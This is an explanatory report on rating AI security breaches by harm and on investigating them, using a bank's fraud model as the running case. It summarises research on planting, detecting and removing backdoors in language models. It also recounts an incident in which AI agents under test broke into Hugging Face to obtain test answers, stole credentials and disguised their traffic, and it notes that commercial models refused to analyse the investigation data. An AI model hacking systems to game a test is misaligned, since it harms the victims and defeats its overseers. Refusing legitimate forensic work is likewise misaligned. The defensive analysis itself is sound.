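This highest rating, called the high-water mark, determines which baseline, or standard set of security controls, an agency starts from. The power plant is rated high. Three levels for three objectives allow 27 combinations, of which 19 are rated high overall, seven moderate and one low.

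The method is cautious because a system that matters greatly in any one respect gets strong protection in all of them. It is also wasteful, since the power plant would start with the full set of high-level controls, including those for confidentiality, which its managers rated only moderate.

### Three ratings instead of one

The US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for systems such as those of the military and intelligence agencies, rejects that last step. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), usually called CNSSI 1253, uses the impact levels from FIPS 199 but keeps the three values separate, written as a string such as M-M-H for moderate, moderate and high.

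According to CNSS, three separate values let an agency choose controls more precisely at the start, so it has less to adjust afterwards. CNSS marks each control in its baselines with the objectives that the control serves. The power plant would be rated M-H-H, so its operators would start with moderate controls for confidentiality and high ones for the other two objectives.

CNSS also forbids agencies from changing a rating to suit managers who want stricter or looser controls. They must keep the rating, adjust the controls instead and record why. This rule matters for any scoring scheme because a manager with a tight budget has a reason to rate a potential loss as only moderate.

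The US Department of Defense uses CNSSI 1253 for all its systems, including those that aren't national security systems. It applies the same rule to AI in its guide to managing the cybersecurity risks of AI (DoD, 2025).

### Scoring the bank's three breaches

NIST designed the impact levels to rate a system before anything goes wrong, but an assessor can also use them to describe a breach that has happened. FIPS 199 invites some private organisations to consider using the standard. The bank's ratings depend on a few assumptions.

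In breach A, the intruder copied the weights and every customer's records. If fines and compensation would cost the bank a major sum, the harm to confidentiality is rated high. The intruder didn't change anything or stop the system from running, so the harms to integrity and availability get the lowest rating, low.

In breach B, the intruder read nothing of value, so the confidentiality impact is low. The corrupted model misses 600 more frauds a day, at $200 each. If the bank takes 30 days to notice, it loses $3.6 million, which it considers major, so the integrity impact is high. The availability impact is moderate if a model that gives bad answers is considered partly unavailable.

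In breach C, the harm to confidentiality is again low. The harm to integrity is high because the backdoor could let marked payments through. If the gang sent 1,000 marked payments a day, about 890 more would pass than without the marker, costing the bank an extra $178,000 a day. The harm to availability is low because ordinary screening works as before.

| Breach | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | High-water mark |
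|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stolen weights and records | High | Low | Low | High |
| B: corrupted model | Low | High | Moderate | High |
| C: backdoor | Low | High | Low | High |

A manager who saw only the last column would know that something serious had happened, but not whether to warn customers or restore the weights.

The separate values distinguish breach A from the other two, but they barely distinguish B from C, because the main harm of both is under integrity. The only difference is B's moderate rating for availability, which depends on a disputed reading of the term. An assessor who reads it narrowly would rate availability low, because the model answered every query on time. B and C would then both be L-H-L, although the model in B misses 40% of all fraud and the model in C misses almost all of one gang's.

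The bank needs different headings, because a finer scale wouldn't solve this. If it scored integrity from 1 to 100, breach B might get 80 and breach C 85, and a reader still couldn't tell which model was failing and which was secretly steerable.

| Breach | Secrets exposed | Ordinary fraud caught | Extra fraud that a crafted input gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weights and all customer records | 90%, as before | 15 points for the thief, 8 for an outsider |
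| B | None of value | 60%, down from 90% | Unknown until somebody tests it |
| C | None of value | 90%, as before | 89 points for anyone with the marker |

The bank could turn these measurements into levels. Each figure in the last column applies only to a particular attacker, and the figures for breach A come from the earlier test with altered amounts.

Susceptibility also fits badly into FIPS 199 because an impact level describes how bad a loss would be, while susceptibility is how often an attack works, which is part of how likely the loss is. NIST expects agencies to judge overall risk by combining impact levels with information about threats and vulnerabilities, so an assessor could properly record the backdoor as a serious vulnerability. But the impact level determines the baseline and is what managers tend to remember, so a backdoor recorded only as a vulnerability is easy to miss.

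### What the current frameworks do

Recent US guidance on AI security mostly takes the federal impact levels as given and adds advice on controls.

DoD keeps the three usual objectives for AI systems: confidentiality, integrity and availability. It considers the first two the main ones in many cases, but adds that troops may also need an AI system's information in time to act on it. It recommends that teams review what a system produces as it develops and consider a new rating, at least at each re-authorisation. This is sensible for AI, because a chatbot that starts out with public leaflets and later gets access to customers' accounts has different security needs.

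However, DoD sets out its expectations for an AI system's performance separately, in the Responsible AI Toolkit from its Chief Digital and AI Officer and in guidance for particular uses. If the bank were a military agency, the team rating its security and the team checking its catch rate would work from different documents. Breach B would concern both teams, and neither document would cover it fully.

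Kressel and colleagues make a similar distinction. They leave the federal rating step largely unchanged and exclude reliability, fairness and explainability because they don't consider these directly related to security. Yet they say model poisoning attacks can undermine a model's reliability, and they recommend recording a model's normal performance as a defence. They therefore treat a fall in performance as a sign of an attack, but not as a harm to score.

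Their list of threats is more helpful than the impact levels for telling breaches apart. It has separate entries for exposed models, exposed data, lost models and poisoned models, each with its own controls. Breach A fits the two entries for exposure. Breach B fits both the entry for lost models, which includes corrupted ones, and the entry for poisoned models. Breach C also fits the entry for poisoned models.

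NIST is developing overlays, which are sets of security controls adapted to a particular technology. In an outline for predictive models, NIST (2026) assumes that every AI system has a moderate impact under FIPS 199 and that its owner has already implemented the moderate baseline. NIST asked for comments on this assumption in January and said it would revisit it.

Moderate is a reasonable starting point for guidance meant for thousands of organisations, but a single level hides differences in how much each harm matters. In one of NIST's two examples, a model reads sensor data to predict when machines will fail, and the main worry is probably wrong or late predictions. In the other, a model screens job applicants' CVs, which are full of personal details, so confidentiality matters much more.

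The outline does offer another way to separate the harms. NIST plans to link each control to the attacks it addresses in the catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues, which separates attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. The proposed controls include differential privacy, input checks and measures of quality. NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. Its project page, updated on 20 October 2026, still has the January outline for download and lists no later draft.

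NIST's other project on the subject, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is a preliminary draft that covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and protecting against attackers who use AI. It arranges its advice by the outcomes a security programme should achieve, under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The bank could use these outcomes to find gaps in its security work, but they don't measure how much harm a breach has done.

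RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that recommends controls based on a user's answers to questions about a system. The guide's section on threats, *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026), rates six types of attack from low to high on both difficulty and consequences.

The scale for consequences mixes the three harms. A moderate rating covers partial exposure of data and temporary or limited misbehaviour by the model. A high rating covers exposure of personal data, persistent or targeted misuse of the model, compromise of the system's integrity and "enablement of further attacks", among other things. All three of the bank's breaches would again be rated high, each for a different reason. RAND also allows ratings in between, such as moderate to high, but these show only how serious an attack is, not what kind of damage it does.

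Susceptibility fits better under RAND's separate rating for difficulty. An attack is difficult if it takes advanced skills or deep access, such as access to the weights, and easy if almost anyone could carry it out with ordinary tools. Planting the backdoor in breach C was difficult, but once it was there, anyone who knew the marker could easily fool the model. An assessor could record this drop in difficulty without changing the rating for consequences.

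### Scores built from weighted factors

*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) sets out a method for scoring how well an organisation protects its AI, with higher scores meaning better protection. It lists 31 factors, from the quality of training labels to backups and staff training. Each factor has fixed weights from 0 to 5 for its contributions to confidentiality, integrity and availability. There is one set of weights for preventing trouble and another for responding to it, so the method produces six scores.

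The organisation then decides how relevant each factor is to a given asset, also from 0 to 5, and how well it has put the factor into practice, from 0 to 1. If factor *i* has weight *b*, relevance *m* and implementation score *s*, its share of the protection is

*w*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / (sum of *b*ₖ*m*ₖ over all factors),

and the asset's protection score for that objective is the sum of *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ.

Breier and colleagues illustrate this with three factors, which they suggest could be load balancing (spreading work over several machines), secure data storage and robust training. For one asset, the factors' relevances are 1, 2 and 5, and their preventive weights for confidentiality are 0, 2 and 4. Multiplying each relevance by its weight gives 0, 4 and 20, so robust training accounts for 20/24, or 83%, of the score.

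| Factor | Share of confidentiality | Share of integrity | Share of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Secure storage | 17% | 23% | 33% |
| Robust training | 83% | 77% | 0% |

Suppose an organisation fully implements robust training, half implements secure storage and does nothing about load balancing. It scores 0.92 for confidentiality, 0.88 for integrity and 0.17 for availability, an average of 0.66. Another organisation could get the same average with no weak spot by implementing all three factors to a level of 0.66. Judged by their averages, the two look equally safe, although the first has hardly any protection against an outage. Breier and colleagues suggest that organisations can guard against this by setting minimum scores.

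The example also gives robust training a strong positive weight for confidentiality, although Song and colleagues found that it usually made training records easier to identify. The weights run from 0 to 5, so the method can't represent a protection that reduces one harm and increases another. A bank that followed the method could adopt robust training and raise its confidentiality score while making its customers' privacy worse.

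This method doesn't give each of the three harms its own score either. Resistance to crafted inputs is one of the 31 factors, but it is combined with other factors in the totals for confidentiality and integrity. Several factors, such as label quality, affect how well the model works, but none of the six scores measures its performance.

Security teams commonly rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 4, an assessor separately rates a flaw's effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, both for the vulnerable system and for other systems an attacker could reach through it. CVSS then combines these ratings with how easy the flaw is to exploit and gives one severity score. The individual ratings stay on record next to the score, which is a good compromise. But CVSS, like CNSSI 1253, doesn't distinguish wrecking a model from planting a backdoor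 in it. A flaw that lets an intruder overwrite the bank's weights gets the same integrity rating in both cases.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities that builds on CVSS. It focuses particularly on AI agents and accounts for features such as how much an agent can do without a person's approval. This should help with cases like EchoLeak, where the damage depended on the assistant's access, but the system still produces a single score.

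AI weaknesses may also fit poorly into a system designed for software flaws. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) identify 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI and conclude that many are only partly patchable, because they come from the way models learn and not from a mistake in the code. They call for clear criteria for fitting such weaknesses into existing vulnerability management, and for tests that allow for chance, since the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. A team can close the record of an ordinary flaw once it has installed the patch, but if crafted inputs fool a model 25% of the time, the team would have to keep the record open and update the percentage.

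### When one score is useful

Suppose the bank has 40 AI systems and enough staff to examine five of them this year. Three separate ratings for each system aren't enough to choose which five. A system rated H-L-L is worse than one rated L-H-L in one respect and better in another, so the bank has to decide how much a loss of secrets matters compared with a loss of integrity. With a single score, the bank makes that decision once and applies it to all 40 systems.

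Setting a budget requires something similar. Breier and colleagues add up the scores they want to improve and look for the lowest cost per unit of protection. They assume that the first and last steps in implementing a factor are expensive and the middle ones cheap. In their example, the best value comes from implementing load balancing to 0.8 and the other two factors to 0.7. An organisation couldn't do this calculation with three separate scores and no way to convert between them. Breier and colleagues leave out legal penalties, though. European data protection law allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, which could easily change the best way to spend the money.

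A single score also requires a method for combining the three harms, and the simple methods have serious faults. The high-water mark ignores every harm except the worst. The clumsy intruder who stole the bank's records, planted a backdoor and lowered the catch rate to 80% would get the same rating as the intruder in breach A, who only stole.

Adding up the ratings has the opposite fault. If low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, breaches A and C score 5 and breach B scores 6. Breach B comes out worst only because the assessor recorded the same missed frauds under both integrity and availability. (The numbers are also just labels. Nothing in FIPS 199 makes a high impact three times as bad as a low one.)

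Money is a better common unit, because fraud losses and compensation payments can be added together. But some harms are hard to price, such as the distress of customers whose records are for sale. Even if the bank can price every harm, it has to count each loss only once.

### Counting the same loss twice

Some of the harms lead to others, so separate scores can count the same loss twice. When the thief in breach A used the stolen weights to adjust the gang's payments, 30 more frauds passed each day, costing $6,000 a day. An assessor might add that $6,000 to the cost of the leak, since the leak helped to cause it. A colleague assessing manipulation would count the same 30 payments, and the report would then show a loss of $12,000 a day, twice what the bank lost.

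RAND's scale makes double counting easy, because a breach can get a high rating for enabling further attacks, which then get ratings of their own. The power plant's managers did something similar when they raised the confidentiality rating because of the damage an outsider could do with knowledge of the system. These practices are a problem only when someone adds the ratings together.

A forecast shows the size of the error. Suppose the bank puts the chance of a theft like breach A in the coming year at 10%, and the direct cost of one, such as compensation and new credentials, at $5 million. A campaign of crafted payments would cost another $2 million. The bank thinks such a campaign has a 50% chance of happening after a theft and a 10% chance otherwise. The overall chance of a campaign is then

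0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 14%,

and the expected loss for the year is

0.10 × $5,000,000 + 0.14 × $2,000,000 = $780,000.

| How the assessor counts | Under exposed secrets | Under manipulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss once, where it occurs | $500,000 | $280,000 | $780,000 |
| Campaigns after a theft under both | $600,000 | $280,000 | $880,000 |
| Campaigns after a theft under exposed secrets, others nowhere | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 |

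The assessor in the last row tried to avoid double counting by treating manipulation as a consequence of leaks. The resulting total is too low because it leaves out campaigns by fraudsters who have stolen nothing but can still craft payments to manipulate the system.

Counting each loss once, where it occurs, gives the right total but understates what the bank would gain by preventing theft. If nobody could steal the weights, the bank would avoid the $500,000 loss, and the chance of a campaign would fall from 14% to 10%, saving another $80,000. Preventing theft is therefore worth $580,000 a year, and making the model impossible to fool would be worth $280,000. These figures add up to $860,000, more than the bank expects to lose, because both include the same $80,000. A security team and a modelling team could both include that $80,000 in their budget requests in good faith. The assessor should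 record which losses depend on an earlier harm so that whoever approves the budgets knows about the overlap.

This is a problem only where one harm causes another. The clumsy intruder caused three harms with one act, but the stolen records, the extra missed frauds and the marked payments are different losses, so the bank should count all of them. The evidence doesn't indicate that worse performance makes a system easier to manipulate, so an assessor has no reason to reduce one of those scores because of the other.

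### Three harms, three jobs

The case for separate scores is mostly practical. Different people at the bank would deal with each harm, and they would need to respond differently.

| Harm | Who deals with it | How they test for it | What they do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed secrets | Security and data protection staff | Look for copying in the access logs | Replace credentials and warn customers |
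| Worse performance | The team that builds the fraud model | Run saved frauds through the live system | Restore clean weights or correct the data |
| Easier manipulation | Testers who attack the model | Attack it with a stated level of access | Remove the backdoor, retrain the model or add another check |

CNSS already divides rating in a similar way. Each information owner sets the impact level for their own information, and a system may hold information from several owners. At the bank, the department responsible for customer records would rate those records, and the fraud department would rate the model's weights.

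Separate scores also help the bank choose controls. Kressel and colleagues consider access control the main defence against both the loss and the exposure of a model, but they emphasise limits on writing to prevent loss and limits on copying data out to prevent exposure. Limits on writing would help against both B and C, so it makes sense to group them under integrity for this purpose. The bank has good reason to keep the integrity rating for choosing controls and to record performance and susceptibility separately to describe the damage.

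If the bank also needs a ranking, it can calculate one from the separate scores and publish the weights it used. Anyone who disagrees can then change the weights and recalculate. The bank can't recover the three scores from a single combined score.

If the people responsible for separate scores don't talk to each other, they can miss an attack. Suppose the modelling team sees the catch rate fall to 60%, assumes that fraudsters have changed their habits and retrains the model on recent payments. If the intruder still has access to the training database, the new model may be as bad as the old one, and the security team may never hear about the drop. DoD carries the same risk by covering security in one guide and performance in another document. The three scores therefore belong in one report, and a sharp change in any of them should prompt a check of the other two.

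## After a breach, how can investigators tell which harms occurred?

The bank needs a different kind of evidence to score each of the three harms. A thief may leave traces in access and network logs, if the bank kept them. The bank can detect lost performance by retesting the system and comparing the results with stored ones. A planted weakness may not show up in the logs or the tests, so investigators have to look for it in file signatures, training records and the model's weights.

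Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an article for companies planning their response to AI breaches, warns that evidence of a compromised model is weaker than evidence of an ordinary break-in. A tampered model's answers may shift only slightly, much as they do with drift, and poisoning may have happened months before anyone notices. The warning is fair for a company that has only the suspect model to examine, but one that kept a trusted copy from before the breach can often get firmer answers.

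### Traces of copying

Access logs record which account opened which file. Network flow logs record how much data was sent and where, but not its contents, so they are more useful for identifying the theft of large secrets than small ones.

Suppose the bank's servers normally send out between 40 and 60 gigabytes a day. A thief who copied a 140-gigabyte language model in one day would cause an obvious spike in traffic. Copying it over a week would add 20 gigabytes a day, which should still stand out. But a million customer records take up only about 1 gigabyte, well within the normal variation, and a password takes up almost nothing. Normal traffic is therefore good evidence that nobody copied the model over that connection, but almost no evidence about whether anyone stole a password.

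For small secrets, the bank has to rely on access logs. An intruder with enough privileges can delete log entries, so the bank should keep a copy on a separate system. If logs for part of the period are missing, the bank can't rule out theft.

Model extraction through queries is even harder to trace because, as Legal 500 points out, the attacker uses the system as its designers intended. Only the number and pattern of the queries might look unusual.

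### Retesting against a baseline

The bank can run its saved payments through the live system and compare the catch rate with the stored figure. If it also has a copy of the model from before the breach, it can compare the two models' scores payment by payment.

A fraud model normally gives the same payment the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. If rescoring an old payment gives a clearly different score, something has changed. The bank can therefore detect a change without the hundreds of labelled frauds needed to detect a falling catch rate on new payments. Comparing old and new scores can also reveal changes that don't affect the catch rate. If tampering makes the model miss 50 frauds it used to catch and catch 50 it used to miss, the catch rate stays the same even though 100 decisions have changed.

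This test can also help locate the damage. If the current weights file gives the right scores on an isolated machine but the live system gives wrong ones, the fault is probably in the live copy of the weights, the settings or the software that prepares the data.

A model with a backdoor can pass all of these tests, because the saved payments almost certainly don't contain the trigger. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), researchers planted backdoors in language models that can use tools, such as programs for looking up or sending data. The models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, fell by less than 1%, but the triggers worked more than 94% of the time.

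In the same experiments, triggers of two or more words went off by accident in 0.1% to 0.3% of ordinary queries, or 5 to 15 times in 5,000. These accidents would barely change a benchmark score, but investigators might notice them by checking where the assistant had sent data.

### What a matching file hash proves

If the bank recorded a hash, or fingerprint, of its weights file before the breach, it can recalculate the hash and compare the two. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to alter a file and keep the same hash, so a match shows that the file hasn't changed since the bank recorded the hash. A digital signature also shows whose key was used to sign the file.

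Checking a file against its recorded hash or signature works only if the intruder couldn't replace the hash or use the signing key. An intruder who could do either could make a tampered file look approved.

A match also can't rule out poisoning before the bank approved the file, or changes to the copy of the weights in memory.

If the hashes differ, the bank knows that the file has changed but not why. The cause could be an intruder, a failing disk or an engineer who forgot to record an update. Comparing the file with a trusted copy shows which weights changed, but not how the changes affect the model.

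Training data need their own records. NSA recommends signing the original dataset, having each person sign the revisions they make, and keeping the history in a ledger that allows additions but no deletions or edits. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stops the run and audits the whole database.

With such a ledger, the bank could list every payment that somebody relabelled during the breach. But an intruder using an employee's stolen key can sign a revision as that employee, so investigators also have to ask the employees whether they made the changes.

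### Why a clean result for one harm doesn't clear the others

Each check covers a different part of the system or a different kind of behaviour.

| Check | What a clean result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access and network logs | Nobody copied a secret in a way the logs would record | Tampering, and theft by other routes |
| Saved payments | The system handles ordinary payments as before | Theft and backdoors |
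| Hash of the weights file | The file is the one the bank approved | Theft, earlier poisoning and changes in memory |
| Training ledger | Nobody made an unapproved change to the data | Theft and direct changes to the weights |
| Backdoor scan | The model has no backdoor of a kind the scan can find | Theft and other kinds of backdoor |

A calculation shows how little the wrong test contributes. Suppose the bank puts the chance that the intruder planted a backdoor at 20%. It runs its usual performance test, which 95% of clean models and 94% of models with a backdoor would pass. If the model passes, the chance of a backdoor is

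(0.20 × 0.94) / (0.20 × 0.94 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 19.8%.

The bank has learned almost nothing. Now suppose it uses a scan that finds 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If the scan finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%.

Neither test affects the chance that the intruder copied customer records, because copying them doesn't change the model.

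### How well do backdoor scans work?

In the best-known early study, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and found that the backdoors survived standard safety training. Training the models on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour could even teach them to hide it better. A developer therefore can't assume that later training will remove a backdoor, although Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a simple one.

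Researchers have since tested several ways to find backdoors directly. The experiments below all used language models, so they are more relevant to the bank's chatbot than to its fraud model.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one approach, which scans for unusual patterns in how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The scan flags a model that scores higher than every model in a clean comparison group. It caught every backdoor in the paper, which covered GPT-2, Qwen and SmolLM2 models.

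The scan also flagged two of six clean models, because they had learned in smaller steps than the clean models used to set the threshold. After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the changes, the scan flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. But with only six clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. The threshold for Qwen was set using only one clean model, and the least obvious backdoor there scored only 1.34 times the threshold. The scan also doesn't identify the trigger, a task the paper calls "the hard problem".

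A customer who can't see the weights has to look for a backdoor through the model's answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compared two ways of doing this on six models. Feeding a model's output back in as its next input found a trigger in 2.16% of iterations, while repeating the same prompt found one in 0.83%.

If every model had the higher rate and each iteration were independent, 200 iterations would find at least one trigger about 99% of the time. But neither method found anything on one of the six models, so the average is a poor guide to what either would find on another model. Feeding outputs back also raised false alarms in 2 of 1,185 iterations on clean models. At that rate, 200 iterations on a clean model would raise at least one false alarm about 29% of the time. Repeating the same prompt raised none in 1,200 iterations.

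Other detectors work only when someone uses the trigger. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a common method for speeding up language models, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a trigger makes the large model behave strangely, the large model rejects more of the draft. Only 0.0% to 0.3% of queries with a trigger produced an acceptance rate in the normal range.

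Those backdoors worked almost every time, and *SpecGuard* would miss more queries if a trigger worked only occasionally. It could also fail if the small model had the same backdoor, because both models would then give the same malicious answer. False alarms came mostly from ordinary queries with short answers.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested how well several detectors separate triggered inputs from normal ones. It reports AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With a simple, well-learned trigger, the paper's own method and older detectors, which look for unusual activity inside the model, scored above 0.94. When the trigger depended on context, two of the older detectors did little better than guessing, while the new method was nearly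 perfect. The new method also worked on a model whose makers had disguised its internal activity.

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose the bank's chatbot gets 100,000 queries a day, and 10 of them contain a trigger. A detector that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 1,010 alarms, of which about 10 would be real.

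After a breach, the bank could run such a detector on stored chats as well as new ones. The detector would find nothing if the attacker hadn't used the trigger yet.

### Removing a backdoor

*BackFlush* (2026) tests ways of removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Before treatment, the triggers, which included typos, phrases and repeated words, worked 95% to 99% of the time. One version of the method cut the success rate to between 1% and 4% but made the model's writing worse, with a perplexity of 10 to 14. Another version cut the rate to below 1% and kept perplexity at about 6.

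The same work detects backdoors using the fact that a model that already has one learns another more easily. An investigator can therefore add a harmless backdoor to a copy of the model and check whether the copy's error starts out unusually low. The demonstration used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta.

They could measure how well the removal worked because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. The bank doesn't know the marker, so it can't run the same test on its model. If it has a trusted copy of the weights, restoring that copy is safer than trying to clean the suspect one.

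### What the bank can recover

| What the intruder did | How the bank repairs it | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Copied credentials | Cancels and replaces them | Anything the intruder already did with them |
| Copied weights or customer records | Warns customers and considers a new model | The thief still has the copies |
| Changed the weights or settings | Restores trusted copies | Losses in the meantime |
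| Poisoned the training data | Removes the bad records and retrains affected models | Losses in the meantime |

Correcting the training database doesn't repair a model already trained on it. The NSA suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but notes that this works only during training.

A backup is trustworthy only if it predates the tampering. If the bank trained its current model after the intruder got in, the last trusted copy may be an older and less accurate model. Suppose that model catches 85% of fraud instead of 90%, which costs the bank another $20,000 a day. A gang using a backdoor for 1,000 payments a day would cost it $178,000. Going back to the older model while a new one is in training is worthwhile if the chance of such a gang at work is above

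20,000 / 178,000 ≈ 11%.

If the bank assumes that any backdoor would be used this heavily, its initial estimate of 20% justifies the switch, but the 2.6% that remains after a clean scan does not. The 2.6% figure depends on a detection rate that nobody has established for fraud models.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

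According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the second report, the agents reached five datasets with solutions to security challenges and read an internal database. They didn't write to the database, and network flow logs ruled out bulk extraction. noze concludes that the breach didn't affect customer data, but adds that no outside investigator had confirmed the company's account.

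Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls the company's conclusions "bounded findings", because logs that show no bulk extraction don't prove that nothing was taken. But SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a post by a security company, describes two public repositories where the agents had stored 544 items. The security company retrieved 510 of them, including stolen files. Those items came from less than nine hours of an operation that lasted about 108. OpenAI's technical report adds that its agents downloaded four private code repositories.

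The number of stolen credentials was also easy to underestimate. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, because the agents had scrambled their traffic. Investigators found the rest after unscrambling it. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew about and began a wider replacement as a precaution, which was sensible given how much a first search can miss. When OpenAI later asked it to cancel credentials that the agents had used, Hugging Face had already cancelled them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

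Hugging Face's evidence about its own software is stronger. The agents had gained permission to change its code, so tampering was possible. The company reviewed the code's history and found no unauthorised changes. Its published packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run) also matched their expected hashes.

The company reported no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts, but it didn't explain in its 16 July statement how it checked them. Even a matching hash for every model would show only that the files hadn't changed on its servers. A user could have uploaded a model that already had a backdoor.

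In the same statement, the company apologised for any disruption but didn't say whether its service had slowed down or stopped.

Hugging Face had unusually good evidence. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions, partly from the agents' own logs on an outside machine they had used, and most victims never see their intruder's records. Commercial AI models unexpectedly refused to analyse the attack data, apparently mistaking the investigation for an attack, so the investigators ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the data from leaving the company.

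### If the bank knows only that someone had write access

Suppose the bank learns that an intruder had write access to its fraud system for a week, and nothing more. Someone who can change files can usually read them too, so the bank has to consider all three harms. It could investigate in this order:

1. Cut off the intruder's access, cancel every credential the intruder could have read and stop automatic retraining. Before restarting any server, save the logs, the files and the contents of memory. A restart reloads the weights from disk, which may repair damage in memory but also destroys the evidence of it.

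2. Compare the weights, software and settings with hashes that the bank recorded before that week and kept out of the intruder's reach. If a file doesn't match, restore the trusted version and keep the altered one for study.

3. Run the saved payments through the system as the intruder left it, on an isolated copy if necessary, and compare each score with the trusted model's. If the scores differ although the files match, examine the saved memory and the outside services that supply data.

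4. List every change to the training data during the week and every model trained since then. If the bank has no reliable record of the changes, it should treat all the data the intruder could have altered as suspect and retrain from an earlier copy.

5. Search the access and network logs for copying. A separate team should start this on the first day, because laws that require companies to notify people of a breach generally apply when someone acquires certain personal information.

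6. Scan for backdoors if the bank can't trace the current model to an approved file and clean training data. A clean scan lowers the suspicion, but isn't a reason to keep a suspect model when a trusted one is available.

7. Record each harm as confirmed, not found or unknown, with the evidence and the period it covers. If the access logs cover only five of the seven days and show no copying, the entry for customer records is "unknown". The bank then has to decide whether to warn its customers without knowing whether anyone took their data.
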